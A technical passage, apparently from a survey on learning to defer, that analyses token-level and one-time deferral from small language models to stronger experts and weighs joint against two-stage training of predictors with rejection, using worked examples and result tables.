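where the sum runs over all possible sequences $y'$, and $L$ is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1. At the minimum, each sequence has a probability proportional to its expected similarity to the correct one. In the example, noun–verb gets 0.325 and noun–noun 0.275, so the model returns the better answer. Apart from minimizability gaps, the excess task loss is at most $2\sqrt{u}$ for a surrogate excess of $u$.

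This loss has a flattening problem like the one with several experts. Suppose each word has two possible tags, the correct tags are certain, and $L$ is the share of wrong tags. A model that scores each word separately then gives each correct tag a probability of $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2l}$ in a sentence of $l$ words. The probability is 0.55 for ten words and 0.505 for a hundred, so small errors in the scores can change many tags.

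Computing the loss is also hard because it sums over exponentially many sequences. If the score depends only on short runs of $p$ neighbouring tags, Mao and colleagues can compute the gradient in time proportional to $l\,k^p$, where $l$ is the number of words and $k$ is the number of possible tags. For 20 words, ten tags and runs of two, that is on the order of 2,000 steps. A language model scores each token using the entire prefix, so it can't use this shortcut. The paper contains no experiments.

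When the predictor is trained separately, this result bounds the first-stage error in the two-stage guarantee. Joint training is harder. Replacing $L$ with the structured logistic loss in the joint surrogate would give the predictor a gradient, but it would give the deferral rule misleading costs. In the ten-word example, the loss is about 3,500 at its minimum, or 6.9 after dividing by the total similarity, even though the predictor makes no mistakes. The rule would therefore defer to an expert with a cost of 0.3. One could train the rule with the true loss and the predictor with the structured surrogate, but the existing joint theorem doesn't cover two separate objectives.

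Some related methods learn when to abstain from predicting parts of an output. Garcia, Clavel and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Output Learning with Abstention*, learn the predictor and the abstention function together, and bound the pair's excess risk by the error of an ordinary regression. *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025) proves that a convex surrogate is consistent when a system makes several yes-or-no predictions and may abstain on any of them. A joint deferral method would also have to include an expert and account for the expert's errors, which neither method does.

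### A price that grows with length

The main objection to deferring whole sequences is that the system incurs a penalty for replacing tokens that were already right. Suppose a summary has 200 tokens, the loss is 1 minus ROUGE, and each token deferred to a larger model adds a penalty of 0.001. Replacing the whole summary adds 0.2. If the only fault is a stretch of ten tokens that raises the loss by 0.1, the system should keep the faulty summary rather than replace all of it. Replacing just those ten tokens would add only 0.01, so it would be well worth doing. Rayan and Tewari designed partial deferral for such cases.

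The objection is weaker when the expert's price doesn't depend on how much the expert writes. A human editor may have to read the whole summary before correcting ten tokens, so a partial correction could cost nearly as much as a new summary.

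## Deferring part of a sequence

Deferring just the uncertain parts of a sequence costs less, and it can also prevent later mistakes. Rayan and Tewari point out that a model writing one token at a time uses its own earlier output as input, so an early mistake can make later tokens worse. If the expert supplies the correct token at that point, the model avoids this and may need less help with the rest.

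Rayan and Tewari use the term "token-level deferral" for the version in which experts can supply single tokens. One-time deferral is for experts such as a route solver, which would need about as long to choose one city as to complete the tour. Both versions use one expert and a fixed predictor.

### Choosing who writes each token

The system produces token $j$ in three steps:

1. The deferral rule $r_j$ reads the input $x$ and the prefix $\hat y_{<j}$, which may contain tokens from both the predictor and the expert.
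2. If $r_j(x,\hat y_{<j})>0$, the predictor supplies the token. Otherwise the expert does.
3. The system adds the token to the prefix and moves on to token $j+1$.

Write $a_j$ for the loss on the predictor's token and $c_j$ for the cost of using the expert's. The deferral loss for a sequence of $N$ tokens is the average

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(a_j\,\mathbf 1[r_j(x,\hat y_{<j})>0]+c_j\,\mathbf 1[r_j(x,\hat y_{<j})\le 0]\Big).$$

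For a series of numbers, $a_j$ can be a squared error. For text, it can be 1 for a wrong word and 0 for a right one. The cost $c_j$ can be a fee, the expert's own error, or the sum of the two. The surrogate applies the earlier one-expert surrogate at every position:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(c_j\,\Phi(r_j(x,\hat y_{<j}))+a_j\,\Phi(-r_j(x,\hat y_{<j}))\Big).$$

With the logistic $\Phi$, the best score at each position is again the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's expected cost to the predictor's expected loss.

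For example, suppose a small model summarises a news report in four words, and a typical editor would write "Floods shut Leeds station". A word has a loss of 1 if it doesn't appear in the editor's summary, and each word from the expert adds a penalty of 0.10. Editors' summaries vary, so the table gives expected values.

| Prefix | Predictor's expected loss | Expert's expected cost | Best score | Word added |
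|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.41 | Floods (predictor) |
| Floods | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 | shut (expert) |
| Floods shut | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | Leeds (predictor) |
| Floods shut Leeds | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.59 | station (predictor) |

The average loss is $(0.10+0.30+0.20+0.10)/4=0.175$. If the expert wrote all four words at the costs in the table, the average would be 0.22. Without the expert, the predictor would have written "hit" as its second word. Suppose its expected losses on the last two words would then have been 0.50 and 0.40, because reports of floods hitting a place often go on to other subjects. Its average loss would have been 0.40. The expert's one word reduces the loss by 0.30 at the second position and by a total of 0.60 at the last two.

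Training requires the expert's predicted token at each prefix, but the trained system runs the expert only when it defers. Rayan and Tewari contrast this with an earlier token-level rule by Narasimhan and colleagues, which compares the two models' confidence and so must run the expert at every position.

### The consistency theorem and its lower bound on cost

Rayan and Tewari prove that the token-level surrogate is Bayes-consistent for a fixed predictor under three conditions. The predictor's loss on a token must have an upper limit $A$. The expert's cost must lie between two positive numbers, $c_{\min}$ and $C$. And $\Phi$ must be classification-calibrated, as the logistic loss is. Their proof also gives a bound. If the excess surrogate risk is $u$, the excess deferral risk is at most

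$$(A+C)\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{u}{c_{\min}}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the function that bounds the excess error in ordinary two-class classification.

The paper's own summarization experiment violates the condition on the expert's cost. It sets $c_j$ to 1 if the expert's token is missing from the reference summary and 0 if it is present, with no fee, so no positive $c_{\min}$ exists. Adding a small fee would satisfy the condition, but the bound would be very weak. With $A=C=1$, a minimum cost of 0.05 and the logistic loss, a surrogate excess of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.26, although the deferral loss cannot exceed 1.

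Fortunately, the proof doesn't need the lower limit. At a given position, let $s$ be the predictor's expected loss plus the expert's expected cost. Dividing both by $s$ turns the decision into a two-class problem, which gives a bound of $s\,\Gamma(u/s)$. The proof then replaces the $s$ in front with its largest possible value and the $s$ inside with its smallest. But $s\,\Gamma(u/s)$ never falls as $s$ grows, because $\Gamma$ is concave and starts at zero, so one can use the largest value in both places:

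$$(A+C)\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{u}{A+C}\right).$$

In the example, this is 0.20 instead of 1.26. If $s=0$, both writers are always right, so neither choice can be wrong. The summarization setup therefore violates a condition of the printed theorem, but the condition is unnecessary.

### Word losses and the quality of the text

The theorem concerns the average loss per token, and a low average doesn't guarantee a good summary. For example, "Leeds Leeds Leeds Leeds" is perfect under the loss in the summarization experiment, because each word appears in the reference. ROUGE-1, which Rayan and Tewari use to score the finished summaries, counts the repeated word once and gives this summary 0.25.

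Comparing words position by position causes the opposite problem. "The floods shut Leeds" has the wrong word in all four positions, although three of its words are in the reference. Rayan and Tewari describe the token loss as feedback that helps the system produce an accurate sequence, but they don't prove that the two are related. For part-of-speech tags or a series of temperatures, the token loss can match the measure of the whole output, since that measure is usually already an average over positions.

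Another difficulty is that some wrong words matter much more than others. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, on 7.6 million tokens written by the larger model. The small model would have chosen a different next token in 11 per cent of cases. To find out which differences mattered, they had the large model continue from each token and a third model compare the continuations. More than half of the differences were harmless, such as "let us" instead of "let's". The small model's choice changed the course of the reasoning at only 4.9 per cent of all tokens. A loss that checks for an exact match treats harmless and harmful differences alike.

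### Prefixes that depend on the rule

The proof of the token-level theorem compares the learned rule with the best rule at the same prefixes. But a different choice at the first token produces a different prefix for the second, which may change the expected losses of both the predictor and the expert. The proof doesn't account for this, and the theorem fails if the prefixes come from the rule being trained.

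A sequence of two tokens is enough to show it. Suppose the first token has an expected loss of 0.20 whoever writes it, including any fee. The second token's expected losses depend on who wrote the first:

| Writer of first token | Predictor's loss on second | Expert's cost on second | Lower of the two | Lowest surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Expert | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

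The best rule defers both tokens and has an average loss of 0.20. But the logistic surrogate (with base-2 logarithms, as before) is lower when the predictor writes the first token, so minimising it leads to an average loss of 0.275. The surrogate at the second token depends on the expected losses of both the predictor and the expert, whichever one writes that token. A prefix that would give the predictor a high expected loss therefore raises the surrogate, even if the expert can write the second token instead.

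The theorem does hold if the training prefixes come from a fixed source, but its guarantee then applies to those prefixes, which may differ from the ones that arise when the finished system runs. Rayan and Tewari recognise this mismatch and test three ways of producing the prefixes. With teacher forcing, each token comes from whichever writer has the lower loss on the training example. Without it, the rule's decisions determine which writer supplies each token. Scheduled sampling starts with the correct decisions and gradually replaces up to half of them with the rule's own.

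They measured the area under a curve of summary loss against the number of deferred tokens. For a recurrent network, the improvement over random deferral was 7.7 per cent without teacher forcing, 7.6 per cent with scheduled sampling and 6.5 per cent with teacher forcing. The three methods ranked the same way for a simpler network, at 4.1, 4.0 and 3.2 per cent. The standard deviations over five runs were about one percentage point, so this is only mild evidence against teacher forcing. They selected the version without teacher forcing, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

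In practice, gradient training wouldn't specifically push the scores toward the false minimum in the two-token example. A tiny change in a score almost never changes who writes the token, so the gradient doesn't include the score's effect on later prefixes, and each score is adjusted using only the two losses on its own token.

### Words that cause trouble later

This means the trained rule does not account for how its choice of word affects the loss on later words. Suppose many editors would use "hit" somewhere in the flood summary, so that its expected loss is 0.25 instead of 0.60. The loss for the expert's word "shut" is still 0.30, so the token-level rule keeps "hit", whose loss is 0.05 lower. Suppose also that the cheaper writer's expected losses on the last two words are 0.30 each after "Floods hit", but 0.20 and 0.10 after "Floods shut". The total loss on the last three words is then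 $0.25+0.30+0.30=0.85$ if the system keeps "hit", and $0.30+0.20+0.10=0.60$ if it defers.

Rayan and Tewari give early correction as one reason for partial deferral, but their loss does not reward the rule for it. In the first version of the example, the system called the expert at the right moment only because "hit" was already a poor choice for its own position.

In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) had already made this objection to deferring based on immediate outcomes. Their system recommends treatments step by step and can hand any step to a clinician. It compares deferring now with waiting one more step, accounting for the deferrals that may follow in either case and adding a penalty for using the clinician. It works backward from the last step, so it already knows the later values when it considers an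 earlier step. In the flood example, the same calculation compares 0.60 with 0.85 and favors deferring.

Such a calculation needs a value for every possible situation. If either of two writers can produce each word, there are 16 ways to assign the words of a four-word summary, but about $1.6\times10^{60}$ ways for a 200-word text. Methods for language models therefore estimate how a token affects what follows by continuing the text from that token.

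In *CITER*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) complete the answer only when they need to do so to label a position. If the small model's next token matches the reference answer, they label the position for the small model. If only the large model's token matches, they label it for the large model. If neither matches, they add the small model's token, let the current router complete the answer with both models, and label the position for the small model only if the final answer is correct. At least one of the two models got the token right in 80 to 90 per cent of cases, so most labels required no completion.

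They also trained a version that always chose the small model when both tokens were wrong, whatever happened later. The full method needed up to 42 per cent less computation for the same accuracy, or was up to 23 per cent more accurate with the same computation. These are the largest differences across five sets of questions, but they show that the later effects can matter a good deal. Repeating the labelling with the newly trained router reduced computation by about another 5 per cent on one data set, and a third round changed little. The new router changes how the test completions are written, but the prefixes still come from the reference answers, so repeating the labelling removes only part of the mismatch between training and use.

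Fu and colleagues take a stricter approach. They start from the large model's answer and accept a different token from the small model only if the large model could still finish equally well from there. If each check continues to the end of the answer, the final text is guaranteed to be as good as the large model's own. Full continuations take a lot of computation, so in practice they stop at the end of the sentence. Routing by these sentence-level checks solved 16 of 17 competition problems that the large model had solved. The guarantee doesn't extend to the small network they then train to imitate the checks, because it routes tokens without using any continuation.

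### When token costs add up to the right total

It is possible to choose token losses whose sum measures the quality of the whole text. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, using the performance difference lemma from reinforcement learning. The loss for each token is the amount by which it lowers the best total quality still achievable. These token losses add up to the text's shortfall from the best possible result. In the second flood example, choosing "hit" raises the lowest achievable loss for the whole summary from 0.60 to 0.85, so the token loss is 0.25. If the remaining choices are the best available, the whole summary also falls short by 0.25.

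So if at every prefix one of the models produces a token that loses at most $\Delta$ in this sense, a router that always picks that token loses at most $N\Delta$ in total. For 200 tokens and $\Delta=0.001$, the bound is 0.2. The assumption has to hold at every prefix, including unusual ones that never occur in training.

Xiong and colleagues prove that it isn't enough for the assumption to hold at good prefixes. Even if some way of choosing between the models gives a nearly perfect text, no router can be sure of finding it from the prefix and the best achievable values alone. Those values assume an ideal continuation, which the models may be unable to write, so a router might accept a promising word that neither model can continue well. Their remedy goes beyond deferral by letting the router add its own scores to those of the chosen model, so that it can correct a word as well as choose which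 model writes it.

### Handing over the rest of the sequence

One-time deferral avoids much of this difficulty. The rule picks a position $j$, the predictor writes the tokens before it, and the expert writes everything from $j$ on. If $j=1$, the expert writes the whole sequence, and if $j=N+1$, the predictor does. Write $C_j$ for the total cost of handing over at $j$, which includes the error in both parts and the expert's fee. The deferral loss is

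$$\sum_{j\in J} C_j\,\mathbf 1[r(x)=j],$$

where $J$ is the set of positions that the rule may choose. This is the loss for several experts from earlier sections. Each position acts as a separate expert, whose answer consists of the predictor's beginning and the real expert's ending.

Since $C_j$ is the cost of a complete output, it can use any measure of quality and already includes damage to later tokens. In the summarization experiment, Rayan and Tewari use 1 minus the ROUGE-1 score of the combined summary, plus a fee proportional to the number of tokens the expert writes. For the travelling salesman problem, they use the length of the whole tour plus the same kind of fee. The prefixes don't depend on the rule, because they all come from the fixed predictor.

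Suppose the expert in the flood example can only finish summaries that the model has started, for a fee of 0.05 per word. The reference is "Floods shut Leeds station", and the error is the share of the summary's words that aren't in the reference, which here equals 1 minus ROUGE-1.

| Expert starts at | Finished summary | Error | Fee | Cost $C_j$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain shut Leeds station | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
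| 2 | Floods shut Leeds station | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Floods hit Leeds station | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Floods hit London station | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Never | Floods hit London airport | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best choice is to hand over to the expert after the first word. This beats having the expert write everything because it uses the expert less and the predictor's first word is better than the expert's.

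The weights in the last column come from the surrogate

$$\sum_{j\in J}\big(C_{\max}-C_j\big)\,\psi(g(x),j),$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost for the training example, $g(x)$ contains one score per position, and $\psi$ is a classification loss such as cross-entropy. Subtracting every cost from the same number reverses their order, so the cheapest position gets the largest weight. Cross-entropy then makes the probabilities proportional to the expected weights, which in the example gives 0.20, 0.40, 0.27, 0.13 and 0. The largest cost varies from one training example to another, but within each example it is the same for all positions. Averaging over examples therefore keeps the position with the lowest expected cost in front.

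The two-stage surrogate of Mao and colleagues would instead weight each position by the sum of the other positions' costs. Here those weights are 1.80, 2.10, 1.90, 1.70 and 1.50, so the best position's weight is 11 per cent larger than the next. With the weights of Rayan and Tewari the difference is 50 per cent, because they subtract each cost from the largest one. A very high cost at one position would still make the other positions' weights nearly equal, as one very bad expert does to the weights of the other experts.

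### The required difference and the restricted set

Rayan and Tewari prove that this surrogate is Bayes-consistent for a fixed predictor if the costs are bounded and at least two positions differ in cost by more than some $\Delta>0$. If all positions cost the same, every weight is zero, and normalizing the weights into probabilities, a step in the proof, would mean dividing by zero. This could happen if the expert charged nothing and always continued exactly as the predictor would have. A fee per token usually prevents it, since deferring earlier then costs more even if the text stays the same.

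The condition is harmless for the same reason as the lower limit on the token-level cost. If all positions cost the same, every choice is equally good, and the example adds nothing to the excess of either loss. The printed bound contains $\Delta$ in a denominator, but the earlier argument removes it. With five positions, total costs of at most 1 and $\Delta=0.05$, a surrogate excess of 0.001 gives a cross-entropy bound of 0.80 as printed and 0.09 without $\Delta$.

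The set $J$ matters more in practice. A summary of 20 tokens has 21 choices, and neighbouring ones often lead to nearly the same result, so the rule must learn distinctions that hardly affect the loss. In the same setting, the bound without $\Delta$ rises from 0.08 with four positions to 0.20 with 21. Preparing the training data also takes longer, because the expert must complete each training text from every position in $J$. Rayan and Tewari therefore allow only some positions, and in their summarization test four positions did better than all 21.

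A restricted set can leave out the best position. If the rule in the flood example may choose only 1, 3 or "never", the best cost is 0.35 instead of 0.15. With only 1 and "never", one-time deferral becomes whole-sequence deferral, and the best cost is 0.45. The theorem compares the learned rule with the best choice within $J$, so it doesn't count this increase in cost.

Rayan and Tewari suggest setting the fee for a whole sequence to the median difference in accuracy between the expert and the predictor on the training data, which makes deferring the whole sequence worthwhile for about half of the training examples. This may produce a useful range of training decisions, but the fee is not based on what the expert actually charges.

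### Deciding before or during the writing

The one-time rule takes only the input in the formula, but in the experiments it also uses the predictor's internal states and its confidence in each token. The theorem allows this because a fixed predictor that always picks its top-scoring token produces the same draft for the same input. However, the predictor must finish its draft before the rule chooses a position, and the system discards everything after that position. This is acceptable if the predictor takes little compute to run.

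The alternative is to decide while the model is still writing the draft. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reviews evidence that a partial answer helps to predict whether the finished one will be right. For example, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that such predictions became more accurate as a reasoning model approached an intermediate answer. Stopping once confidence in the prediction was high enough saved 24 per cent of the tokens without loss of accuracy.

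*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies this idea to deferral. At each step, the system either hands over to a stronger model or lets the weaker one continue and observes its output. It decides using a running estimate of whether the weaker model will eventually succeed. This is an optimal stopping problem, which has a well-developed theory. The weaker model writes every prefix until the handover, so earlier decisions can't change the text on which later ones depend.

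Waiting to defer provides more information but may leave the expert with a worse prefix. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studies language-model agents that take over a task another model has begun, and varies when the handover happens because its effect depends on the timing. A one-time cost includes this effect, provided the training data contain the expert's real continuations from the predictor's prefixes. If one assumed that the expert writes equally well from any prefix, one would underestimate the cost of late handovers.

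Rayan and Tewari suggest another form of deferral, in which the expert writes one continuous stretch and then returns control. Most token-level systems still switch back sooner. According to *TokenRouter* (2026), CITER, R2R and the earlier Co-LLM all return control to the small model after a single token from the large one. R-Stitch is closer to the suggestion, since its small model hands over control when its next token is too uncertain, and the large model keeps writing until its own uncertainty falls below a threshold.

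## Whether joint training gives lower error

The sequence methods of Rayan and Tewari keep the predictor fixed, as do most systems built around a large model. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy this loses. Mao and colleagues found that joint training usually gave lower error, while Li and colleagues argue that fitting the predictor first loses no accuracy if its class is rich enough. Both can be true, so the practical question is how often the predictor's class is too limited and how much error that adds.

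### A straight line for a bent curve

Suppose $x$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$, the true answer is $y=|x|$, and the predictor has to be a straight line. An expert is always right, but consulting it adds 0.02 to the loss.

Ordinary regression gives the constant 0.5, because the downward slope on the left cancels the upward slope on the right. The squared error exceeds 0.02 wherever $|x|$ is more than 0.14 away from 0.5, so the best rule defers about 72 per cent of inputs. The deferrals cost 0.014 and the remaining errors 0.002, for a total of about 0.016. The line $h(x)=x$ is exact on the right half, and deferring the left half costs $0.5\times0.02=0.010$. (Keeping the inputs just left of zero, where the line is still nearly right, lowers this to 0.0095.)

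The difference is larger if the deferral rule must also be linear. The best rule for the constant predictor keeps two separate bands of inputs, around −0.5 and 0.5, and a linear score can't pick out both. The best linear rule for that predictor defers everything, with a loss of 0.020. The other system defers when $x\le0$, which needs only a linear score, so its loss is still 0.010.

Whether training finds the better system depends on the surrogate. If the rule can be any function, the hinge surrogate at its best $r$ is exactly twice the smaller of the two costs, so minimising it also minimises the deferral loss. The logistic surrogate is 0.060 for the constant and 0.064 for $h(x)=x$, each with its best rule, so minimising it can select the worse system even though the example was built to favour joint training. The constant is also a local minimum, so Slow-Start, which begins joint training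 from the ordinary fit, would stay there. With a linear rule the order reverses, to 0.073 for the constant and 0.069 for $h(x)=x$, and the constant is no longer a local minimum.

### Why a richer predictor removes the advantage

A small neural network can represent $|x|$ exactly, with one unit for positive inputs and one for negative. Ordinary regression then finds a perfect predictor, the system never defers, and joint training cannot lower the error. This is a simple case of the result Li and colleagues prove under weak realizability.

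They illustrate this with a classification example adapted from Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which a human who is always right can take over some of 35 points. The most accurate straight line classifies 24 points correctly, but the system has to hand 20 points to the human to get 34 right. With another line, which classifies only 21 correctly, the system gets 34 right by handing over 15. If the boundary is a curve fitted in the ordinary way, the two aims no longer conflict.

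This argument concerns the best function in the class, which may not be identifiable from a finite sample. Ordinary regression gives noisy records the same weight as reliable ones. Suppose 200 patients have the same expected stay, but the variance is 1 for half of them and 25 for the other half. Averaging all 200 stays estimates the expected stay with a mean squared error of 0.065, while averaging only the low-variance half gives 0.010. At a rejection penalty of 4, the system rejects the noisy half, so ignoring those records when fitting the predictor would help, even though the class contains the correct function.

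Ignoring records can also increase error, because a flexible model trained on few cases overfits. The alternating method of Okati and colleagues retrains the predictor on only part of the data. When Li and colleagues adapted it to a fixed rejection penalty, it rejected every test case on all eight data sets at all four penalties, which they attribute to overfitting. On the Wine data with a penalty of 2, its loss was 2.00, compared with about 0.24 for systems with an ordinary network.

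### Linear predictors with neural-network experts

Mao and colleagues compared joint and two-stage training on three UCI data sets, with linear models for both the predictor and the deferral rule. The table gives the mean squared error of the whole system without base costs, with standard deviations over three random splits.

| Data set | Experts | Predictor alone | Joint | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
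| Airfoil | 1 | 23.35 ± 1.90 | 18.98 ± 2.44 | 18.64 ± 1.96 |
| Airfoil | 2 | | 13.16 ± 0.93 | 13.33 ± 0.92 |
| Airfoil | 3 | | 8.53 ± 1.57 | 8.81 ± 1.56 |
| Housing | 1 | 22.72 ± 7.68 | 14.85 ± 5.40 | 16.26 ± 5.58 |
| Housing | 2 | | 14.75 ± 3.53 | 14.82 ± 3.60 |
| Housing | 3 | | 12.43 ± 2.03 | 12.02 ± 1.97 |
| Concrete | 1 | 120.20 ± 8.09 | 104.38 ± 5.55 | 114.73 ± 6.50 |
| Concrete | 2 | | 41.08 ± 2.05 | 44.46 ± 5.34 |
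| Concrete | 3 | | 37.83 ± 2.60 | 36.75 ± 1.76 |

Including nine further comparisons with base costs, joint training had the lower error in 14 of 18. None of the 18 differences is significant at the 5 per cent level in an ordinary unpaired t-test, which requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors with three splits per method. The difference on Concrete with one expert is 2.1 standard errors, and none exceeds 2.4. Some splits are probably harder for both methods, so the differences within each split might show a clearer pattern, but the paper reports only averages.

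On Concrete, the advantage of joint training falls from 10.4 with one expert to 3.4 with two, and with three experts the two-stage system has the lower error, by 1.1. One likely reason is that the logistic surrogate, with several experts, gives kept and deferred cases nearly equal weight in the predictor's training. Another is that better experts leave the predictor few cases to answer. On Housing, Mao reports that the two-stage system defers 91 per cent of cases with one expert, 93 per cent with two and 99 per cent with three. With three experts, the predictor therefore answers only one case in a hundred, so its training can hardly affect the system's error.

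At such rates, the system should be compared with its best expert. On Housing, the third expert alone has an error of 12.72 ± 2.30, and the two-stage system with all three experts has 12.02 ± 1.97. The improvement of 0.70 is about a third of either standard deviation. Mao doesn't give the experts' own errors on Airfoil and Concrete, so the fall from 120 to 37 on Concrete may come mostly from replacing a linear model with a neural network, and only a little from choosing between them case by case.

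The reported errors leave out base costs, which could also change the ranking. On Concrete with three experts and base costs, the two-stage system has an error of 37.51 and the joint system 38.46. If the two-stage system answered 8 percentage points fewer of the cases itself than the joint system did, and sent those to the third expert, whose base cost is 12, its average base cost would be 0.96 higher, which would cancel its lead. Without deferral rates for these tests, nobody can tell which system had the lower deferral loss.

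### Comparisons at matched rejection rates

Cheng and colleagues compared their joint method with two methods designed for a fixed rejection rate. SelectiveNet trains a predictor and a selection function together, with a penalty for missing the target rate. The 2020 plug-in method of Zaoui, Denis and Hebiri first fits the predictor to all the labelled cases. For this comparison, it used a neural network instead of nearest neighbours. For each rejection penalty, they set the target rate of both methods to the rate the joint method had reached, then compared each method's error on the cases it kept.

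The joint method had a lower error than the plug-in method in 16 of 17 comparisons, and than SelectiveNet in 15. The table shows the three rows where the joint method had a higher error than one of the other two, plus the row where it had its largest lead over the plug-in method. Rejection rates are in brackets.

| Data set | Penalty | Joint | Plug-in | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 30 | 19.29 (44%) | 25.13 (48%) | 21.48 (49%) |
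| Auto-mpg | 13 | 7.42 (13%) | 6.68 (11%) | 7.79 (11%) |
| Housing | 20 | 9.59 (9%) | 11.16 (10%) | 8.79 (11%) |
| Abalone | 6 | 2.93 (19%) | 2.94 (18%) | 2.92 (21%) |

All three losses came at the highest penalty tested on that data set, where the system rejects least. This fits the capacity argument, since a predictor gains little from ignoring rejected cases when there are few of them. SelectiveNet also rejected slightly more cases in both rows it won. Most of the 17 differences are small compared with the variation over ten splits. The lead over the plug-in method on Concrete at a penalty of 30 is the clearest, at about three standard errors.

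Only the plug-in results bear on whether joint training lowers error, because SelectiveNet is also trained jointly. But the plug-in method also rejects cases differently, using a threshold on estimated variance where the joint method learns a score from the surrogate loss. A lower error on the kept cases could therefore come from better predictions or from a better choice of cases to keep.

### The same network trained in two ways

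Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the predictor's training by modifying SelectiveNet in two ways. The first version learns only from the cases it expects to accept. The second trains the network on all the cases, then freezes the layers that extract features and trains only the final layers, which predict and select. Across eight data sets and three caps on rejection, the second version had the lower error on answered cases in 13 comparisons and the first in 10, with one tie.

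Whether joint training gives lower error depends on the data set. On Concrete with a 30 per cent cap, training on all cases first gave an error of 35.92, against 66.04 for the joint version. On Airfoil the joint version was better at all three caps, with 4.98 against 6.12 at the highest cap. It was also better on Parkinsons, with 11.72 against 13.56, but the linear error model described earlier, built on features learned from all cases, gave a still lower error of 6.94.

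They conclude that SelectiveNet's earlier success came from its architecture and not from joint learning. The Airfoil results are an exception, but the results for SelectiveNet's usual form give this conclusion some support. That form adds a second output that must predict every case, accepted or not, which partly restores ordinary regression. It beat the version trained only on accepted cases in 16 of 24 comparisons.

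Differences in implementation may affect error more than either choice. On the Concrete dataset, SelectiveNet had an error of 45.16 while rejecting 32 per cent of cases in Li and colleagues' tests, but an error of 28.66 while rejecting 28.5 per cent in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

### Newer comparisons

In 2026, Montreuil and colleagues compared training schedules for image classification. When the classifier and the estimates of the experts' accuracy used separate networks, joint and two-stage training differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. This is to be expected, because their loss adds a term for the classes to a term for each expert, and with separate networks no term affects the training of the others. The result may not carry over to regression, where the surrogate multiplies the predictor's error by a function of the rule.

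Sharing one network improved joint training by about 0.5 percentage points with eight experts, 0.4 with sixteen and 0.3 with thirty-two. It gave better results in 11 of 12 paired runs and tied in the other. Joint training may therefore help in a way unrelated to ignoring deferred cases, by letting the network use the experts' records to learn useful features.

For regression with rejection, *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) pairs each of four predictors with each of four error models, choosing both from linear regression, a random forest and two small neural networks. It compares the resulting 16 systems with SelectiveNet and the kernel rule of Li and colleagues. Testing the argument about richness requires varying the predictor's class, as this comparison does. But SelectiveNet is the only jointly trained system included, so the results don't show what joint training would do for a linear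 predictor. Separate training also has a practical drawback in this design, because the predictor learns from only half the data while another 40 per cent goes to the error model.

None of these regression experiments uses numerical answers from people. The closest is the test on tweets by De and colleagues, described earlier. In that test, fitting a linear model to every case before choosing which cases to give to people did worse than choosing them while fitting the model.

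### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive test would change only how the predictor is trained. One could train a predictor on all the cases and another jointly with a deferral rule, discard that rule, and learn a new one for each predictor by the same two-stage method. Repeating this with predictors from a linear model to a large network would test the capacity argument, which implies that the gap in error should close as the predictor class grows. If the gap instead comes from first-stage errors that more data would correct, it should close as the training set grows, even for a linear predictor.

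The results should include the base costs and the loss from always using the best single option. They should also include both predictors' errors on the same kept cases, which the published comparisons lack. More splits are needed too. Given the variation on Concrete with two experts, a difference of 3.4 would equal three standard errors with about 25 splits. Running these would take little compute with linear models and about a thousand records.

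The choice of experts matters as much. If the experts see only the predictor's inputs, a system with a rich enough predictor stops deferring, and that alone closes the gap between joint training and training the predictor first. The test therefore needs experts with information the predictor lacks, such as doctors who have examined the patients and recorded an estimate for every one. Deferral would then remain useful however good the predictor became, and any remaining advantage of joint training would be evidence against the view that a rich predictor can be trained first without increasing the error.

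## Whether deferring parts of a sequence beats deferring all of it

Researchers also disagree about how much of a sequence to hand over. *TokenRouter* describes commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Cursor as picking one model to write the whole answer to each question. Rayan and Tewari object that this uses the expert for many tokens that the predictor would have got right. But with partial deferral, switching between the predictor and the expert takes time, which many comparisons leave out.

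### The area under the deferral curve

Rayan and Tewari compare rules for deferring by varying the threshold and plotting the system's loss against the number of tokens deferred. A smaller area under this curve means a better trade-off. Deferring at random gives a straight line from the predictor's loss to the expert's.

Suppose summaries have 20 tokens, and the loss is 0.75 if the predictor writes everything and 0.65 if the expert does. The area for random deferral is $20\times0.70=14$. A rule that lowers the loss steadily to 0.65 over the first five deferred tokens, then holds it there, has an area of $5\times0.70+15\times0.65=13.25$. This is 5.4 per cent smaller, and even matching the expert's loss without deferring any tokens would reduce the area by only 7.1 per cent.

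For delivery tours, the loss is the percentage by which a tour is longer than the expert's. It is zero when the expert plans the whole tour, so the largest possible improvement is 100 per cent. The percentage improvements for summaries and tours therefore can't be compared.

### Summaries and tours

In the summary test, a small language model (t5-small) could defer to a larger one (t5-base) on XSUM, a collection of news articles with very short summaries. Summaries had at most 20 tokens, and the loss was 1 minus ROUGE-1. In the other test, a neural network planned tours of 50 randomly placed cities and could defer to Gurobi, an optimisation program. The table gives the percentage improvement over random deferral, averaged over five runs of 100 cases, with standard deviations in brackets.

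| Deferral rule | Summaries | Tours |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, for each token | 7.6 (0.9) | – |
| Confidence threshold, for each token | 5.5 (1.0) | – |
| Learned, one handover | 2.4 (4.0) | 11.5 (2.4) |
| One handover, at the least confident token | −1.5 (2.1) | −4.4 (3.6) |
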